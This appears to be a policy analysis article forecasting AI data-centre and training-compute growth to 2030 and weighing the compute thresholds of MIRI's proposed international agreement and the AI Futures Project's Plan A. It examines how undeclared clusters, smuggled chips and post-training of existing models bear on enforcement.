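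Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* correctly forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it had passed that by late November. The forecasts for 2028 are less certain because they also depend on new chips. Dividing Hyperion's forecast capacity by its planned 1,632 megawatts gives about 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt, twice as many as Colossus 2 has. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but Epoch AI had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July. Hyperion would also have to go from no working AI chips in December 2026 to full size in 13 months.

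SpaceX has proposed a still larger site in Cochise County, Arizona, called Colossus 3, which would use up to six gigawatts. If it had as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would hold up to 7 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the project still needs the county's approval and that Arizona's attorney general has asked to delay a vote planned for December 9. SpaceX estimates that the necessary grid upgrades would cost $3.6 billion.

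### What could slow construction

Developers have partly avoided waiting for grid power by generating their own. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. The company is now building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant as it adds 660,000 GPUs in 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). The new GPUs alone would need roughly 1.3 gigawatts, at about two kilowatts each.

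Local opposition to AI data centres is growing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed building one in their area. It also lists eight projects that opponents or courts had contested, blocked or stopped, and 96 large sites already operating or under construction. Opposition can delay particular sites, but it has not yet stopped the largest ones from growing. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

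A leading developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's total only while the developer takes a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that start with 20% of the world's AI compute between them. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

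Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch calculates that once the leading developers use most AI chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require this spending to more than double annually. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

The largest cloud companies were already on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, so further growth depends on borrowing or other outside money. In August, Epoch's Campbell Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the first obstacle. Investors have since become more cautious, and the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second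 Straight Month*, 2026). Lower share prices make raising money more expensive, which is more likely to affect projects for 2029 and 2030 than sites already under construction.

### How large could a run be in 2028 and 2030?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, projects that the largest training runs of 2028 will use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At its forecast size and 40% utilisation, Hyperion could complete such a run in 156 days at 16-bit precision or 78 days at 8-bit precision. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and two more years at that rate would take it from the level estimated for Mythos to 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP, somewhat above Nesov's projection.

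Nesov expects a shortage of natural text by then. With the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used, the amount of data needed is easy to work out:

- Training compute: 6 × N × 20N = 120N² = 2 × 10^28 FLOP
- Parameters: N = √(2 × 10^28 ÷ 120) ≈ 1.3 × 10^13
- Training data: 20 × 1.3 × 10^13 ≈ 260 trillion tokens

That is about 17 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written around 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Models that activate only part of their network for each token make the shortage worse, because they need more data per active parameter.

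Developers who run short of text can reuse what they have. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text. Developers can also generate synthetic data or use more of the compute for reinforcement learning. A lack of text is therefore unlikely to prevent a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, but it could reduce how much the model gains from the extra compute.

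Epoch AI's best-known projection for 2030 is also from 2024. It found that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, and that power and chip production were the tightest constraints. So far, construction has been fast enough:

- H100-equivalents needed for 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days: 58 million
- Increase needed from Colossus 2 in November 2026: 58 ÷ 1.475 ≈ 39-fold, or 5.3 doublings
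- Time at seven months per doubling: 37 months, to December 2029

The known plans for 2028 leave a smaller margin, because builders starting from Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 would need four more doublings in three years, or one every nine months. Linking several sites would allow each to be smaller. A longer run would also reduce the capacity needed, since 16 million H100-equivalents could perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 180 days at 8-bit precision.

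Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, so 16 million of them would cost around $515 billion at today's prices. If chips keep offering about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, and other costs fall at the same rate, the price would drop to about $180 billion by 2030. That is less than a fifth of what the world now spends on AI chips and data centres in a year, although a single developer would have to raise the money and find enough electricity.

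## How little computing power could still be enough?

A government that wants to cap or halt AI development has to consider the smallest training run or research project that could still produce a dangerous system, whereas developers plan around the largest training run they can afford.

Nobody has measured the minimum, but two detailed plans depend on a guess at it: a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

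### MIRI's limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, which could last for decades. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It sets three limits on training compute:

| Limit | Training compute | Rule | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
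|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Above this, inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods | 7.3 days |
| Post-training limit | 10^23 FLOP | No further training above this on models that predate the agreement | 73 days |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training above this | 2 years |

A fourth limit, on hardware, would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips that share a building or a fast network would count as one cluster.

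MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the time to reach 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s as 730 days. The arithmetic is:

- One H100 at 8-bit precision: 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- 16 of them at 50% utilisation: 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- Time: 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

The figure is therefore correct for 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the same run would take about five years. Assuming fast chips is cautious because it makes a violation look easier. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer couldn't halve its official total by using lower precision.

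### Why 10^24?

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but by the time testers can measure them, it may be too late. A FLOP limit is hard to set because, as MIRI acknowledges, no one can say how much training compute it would take to produce superintelligence, or AI that automates AI research. MIRI doesn't think scaling laws can be used to work out the number while methods and data are improving so quickly.

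Because of this uncertainty, MIRI sets the limit low, at 10^24 FLOP. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars and uses about a quarter of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1 and a fifth of that behind gpt-oss-120b, two strong open models of 2025. MIRI did not think even the leading models of that year posed the danger it was worried about.

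The gap also leaves room for better methods, since MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run two years later would match a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run with 2025 methods. If it fell tenfold a year, the same run would match a 10^26 FLOP run, close to the central estimate for Claude Opus 4. A threshold far below the frontier in FLOP could therefore still allow models as capable as those that worried their developers in 2025.

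MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the methods and data that exist before the agreement. Nobody would inspect runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that this amount won't be enough with whatever methods people discover illegally afterwards.

The first bet looks sound for current methods. By outside estimates, the leading models of 2026 used about a thousand times as much compute as the 10^24 limit allows, and they are not superintelligent. The bet is much weaker against a new kind of algorithm, since 10^24 is also the central estimate that follows from Steven Byrnes's argument about brain-like learning. The bet also covers only superintelligence, and lesser cyber or biological capabilities could become possible with a permitted run much sooner.

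### Plan A and undeclared projects

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes the policies the group recommends. In it, the United States and China follow Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments move AI chips into licensed data centres that each side can audit. They set no fixed FLOP ceiling, but they agree on a limit to how capable the models trained there may become, and they raise it together. Training runs keep growing. Most progress is meant to come from these larger runs because better methods would spread to undeclared projects, while extra chips would stay in the audited sites.

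An undeclared project would have only the chips that auditors failed to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, reports that the project's forecasters expect the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Applied to the rough world total for September 2026, the remainder would be:

- Untraced chips: 1.5% of 39 million ≈ 585,000 H100-equivalents
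- Training compute in 100 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision: about 2 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about 1.5 times the outside estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and 2,000 times MIRI's Strict Threshold. It is an upper figure because it assumes that one project has every missing chip. The forecasters' 80% range for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert, if it started a year before a deal, is 0.1% to 1.4%. With today's stock, that would allow a run of 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

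Evidence from export controls suggests that these shares could be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of all AI chips sold worldwide by then. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000. However, smuggled chips aren't necessarily untraceable. Under Plan A, the Chinese government would also have to declare the chips on its territory, and American inspectors could check its declaration.

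An undeclared project might therefore be able to repeat the largest training runs of 2026. Plan A's authors still expect it to need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, because it would have so little compute for research. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research progress gives a way to check the result:

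- Research compute compared with everyone else's: 500,000 ÷ 100 million = 1/200
- Speed with the same amount of labour: (1/200)^0.45 ≈ 1/11
- Time to do one year's research: about 11 years

The scenario's restrictions take effect roughly a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, so the formula's result matches the scenario's estimate. But the formula assumes that labour can partly replace compute. The same research takes about three years if the two are easier to substitute (a σ of 2) and about 90 if they are complements (a σ of 0.5). The project's AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which would slow the research further, while Plan A's policy of making research public would speed it up. "More than a decade" is a reasonable central estimate, but the range is too wide for a government to rely on that figure.

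Plan A also lets the declared stock of chips keep growing. Tom Davidson objects that if the agreement collapsed, governments or companies could quickly use all those chips for the research it had held back. MIRI's agreement has a milder version of the same problem, because it leaves existing data centres standing. Colossus 2, for example, could perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 minutes at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond to a violation. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing models, and because they expect inspections to work.

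### What existing models change

Someone who already has a capable model can run it, train it further or use it as a teacher, and each of these takes a small part of the original compute. The next table uses DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters are public, with the same assumptions about chip speed as MIRI's 730 days:

| Task | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Train a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of its output | 8 × 10^20 | 14 hours |
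| Train it further, up to MIRI's post-training limit | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Train an equivalent model from the beginning | 4 × 10^24 | 8 years |

The first row applies the rule of six to the amount of text that was enough to distil R1's reasoning. It leaves out the compute used to make the smaller starting model, which is also public.

Running a model takes even less computation, and the main constraint is memory. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's limit would leave undeclared, hold 1,280 gigabytes. DeepSeek V4 Pro would fit, because its 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. A model with 5 trillion parameters, the size assumed earlier for GPT-6 Astra, would need 2,500 gigabytes and would not fit. Many of today's open models could therefore still run on undeclared chips, but a stolen copy of a much larger model might need a cluster big enough that it would have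 to be declared.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, which no government can recall, but governments could still try to prevent large changes to these models. The agreement therefore has a separate limit on post-training.

Under a limit of 10^23 FLOP, someone could train a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters on about 450 billion tokens, over a hundred times the amount used to distil R1. That is plenty to teach a model a specialised subject. Long reinforcement learning is more constrained. Khatri and colleagues' experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the limit. The limit would therefore do more to prevent broad gains in reasoning than to stop someone from teaching a model a narrow body of dangerous knowledge.

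Scher and colleagues write that once a model is dangerous to run, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. They considered the problem manageable because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is out of date, since OpenAI has now rated two models Critical in cybersecurity, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's roughly doubled pace of progress to AI. An agreement signed now would need to check what many data centres are running as well as what they are training.

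Developers can keep the parameters of their most capable models private, but open models have recently caught up within a few months. Once an open model has a capability, using that capability requires only enough compute to run the model.

### Would such low limits forbid harmless work?

In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader warned MIRI that critics would call its ban extreme, because European and Californian laws don't treat models of that size as frontier models. The ban would also affect useful research such as the DNA model Evo 2, which used over twice the permitted compute. MIRI's draft allows for exceptions in areas such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, and people could keep using any model that predates the agreement. But the exceptions would be hard to administer. Evo 2 has obvious medical uses, but further training on viral genomes could make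 it dangerous. Someone would have to judge such projects one by one, which a simple FLOP limit is supposed to avoid.

Sixteen H100s would take about 1,000 years to repeat the training run of Grok 4, which caused no catastrophe, so the hardware limit might also look stricter than necessary. MIRI set it this low because it has to hold as methods improve, and for a threat that no past model has posed. The limit would affect few hobbyists, because hardly any individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* makes a similar point in defence of Plan A. A single H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary phones and laptops don't contain anything like one.

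### Can anyone find the small clusters?

MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues also give rough judgements for larger ones. The table sets these beside what each cluster could do at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation:

| H100s | How hard to find | Compute in one year (FLOP) | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Probably too small to monitor reliably | 5 × 10^23 | 2 years |
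| 100 | May be quite difficult | 3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 × 10^25 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 × 10^26 | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 × 10^27 | 3 hours |

The 730-day figure is reassuring only if inspectors can enforce the limit of 16 chips. If they can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 or more, an undeclared run could use up to around 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the official ceiling. That is still about a thirteenth of the compute estimated for Mythos, so even weak enforcement would keep an undeclared project well behind the frontier of 2026.

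MIRI acknowledges that a higher threshold would be easier to enforce, because a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a 10^24 run on 1,000. It gives this little weight because it mainly wants to avoid setting the limit dangerously high. Another reader of the proposal put enforceability first, arguing that if superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, no government could realistically prevent it, so a sensible plan should not depend on doing so. This is a good argument against lowering limits indefinitely, but it doesn't show that a limit of 10^24 is useless, because the requirement may well be higher.

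Developers might also get around a limit on cluster size by training on scattered hardware. Astral Codex Ten replies that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. That is reassuring for Plan A, which aims to keep undeclared projects far behind the leaders. It is less reassuring for MIRI, because 0.1% of the estimated training compute for Mythos is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the agreement would allow.

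### Why limit research as well?

Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored must shrink as fast as compute requirements do. If requirements fall threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single H100 within three years. If they fall tenfold a year, it would have to drop that far in less than two.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. An entirely new approach might need far less still. For these reasons, their agreement bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much more efficient to train, along with work on faster AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular applications could continue if it didn't advance general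 abilities.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments offer some hope that the danger from small clusters is less urgent than these rates suggest. They found that the computing power needed for small training runs fell by at most about 1.5-fold a year. Even at that rate, a requirement would take nearly six years to fall tenfold, though research aimed at small clusters could shorten that.

Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea and that a ban would be hard to verify. They argue that it is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be much less effective against a handful of people exploring a new approach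 on ordinary computers. Tracking researchers also becomes less effective as AI agents do more of the research.

Plan A would slow the improvement of methods but publish what researchers find, on the assumption that nobody can keep ideas secret for long. This limits how long the arrangement can last. Astral Codex Ten notes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, rivals can no longer make an agreement that works without trust, because anyone might have a few undeclared supercomputers. Plan A therefore aims to finish the work that the delay is meant to allow within a decade or two. MIRI's halt might have to last longer, so it depends much more on stopping the research.
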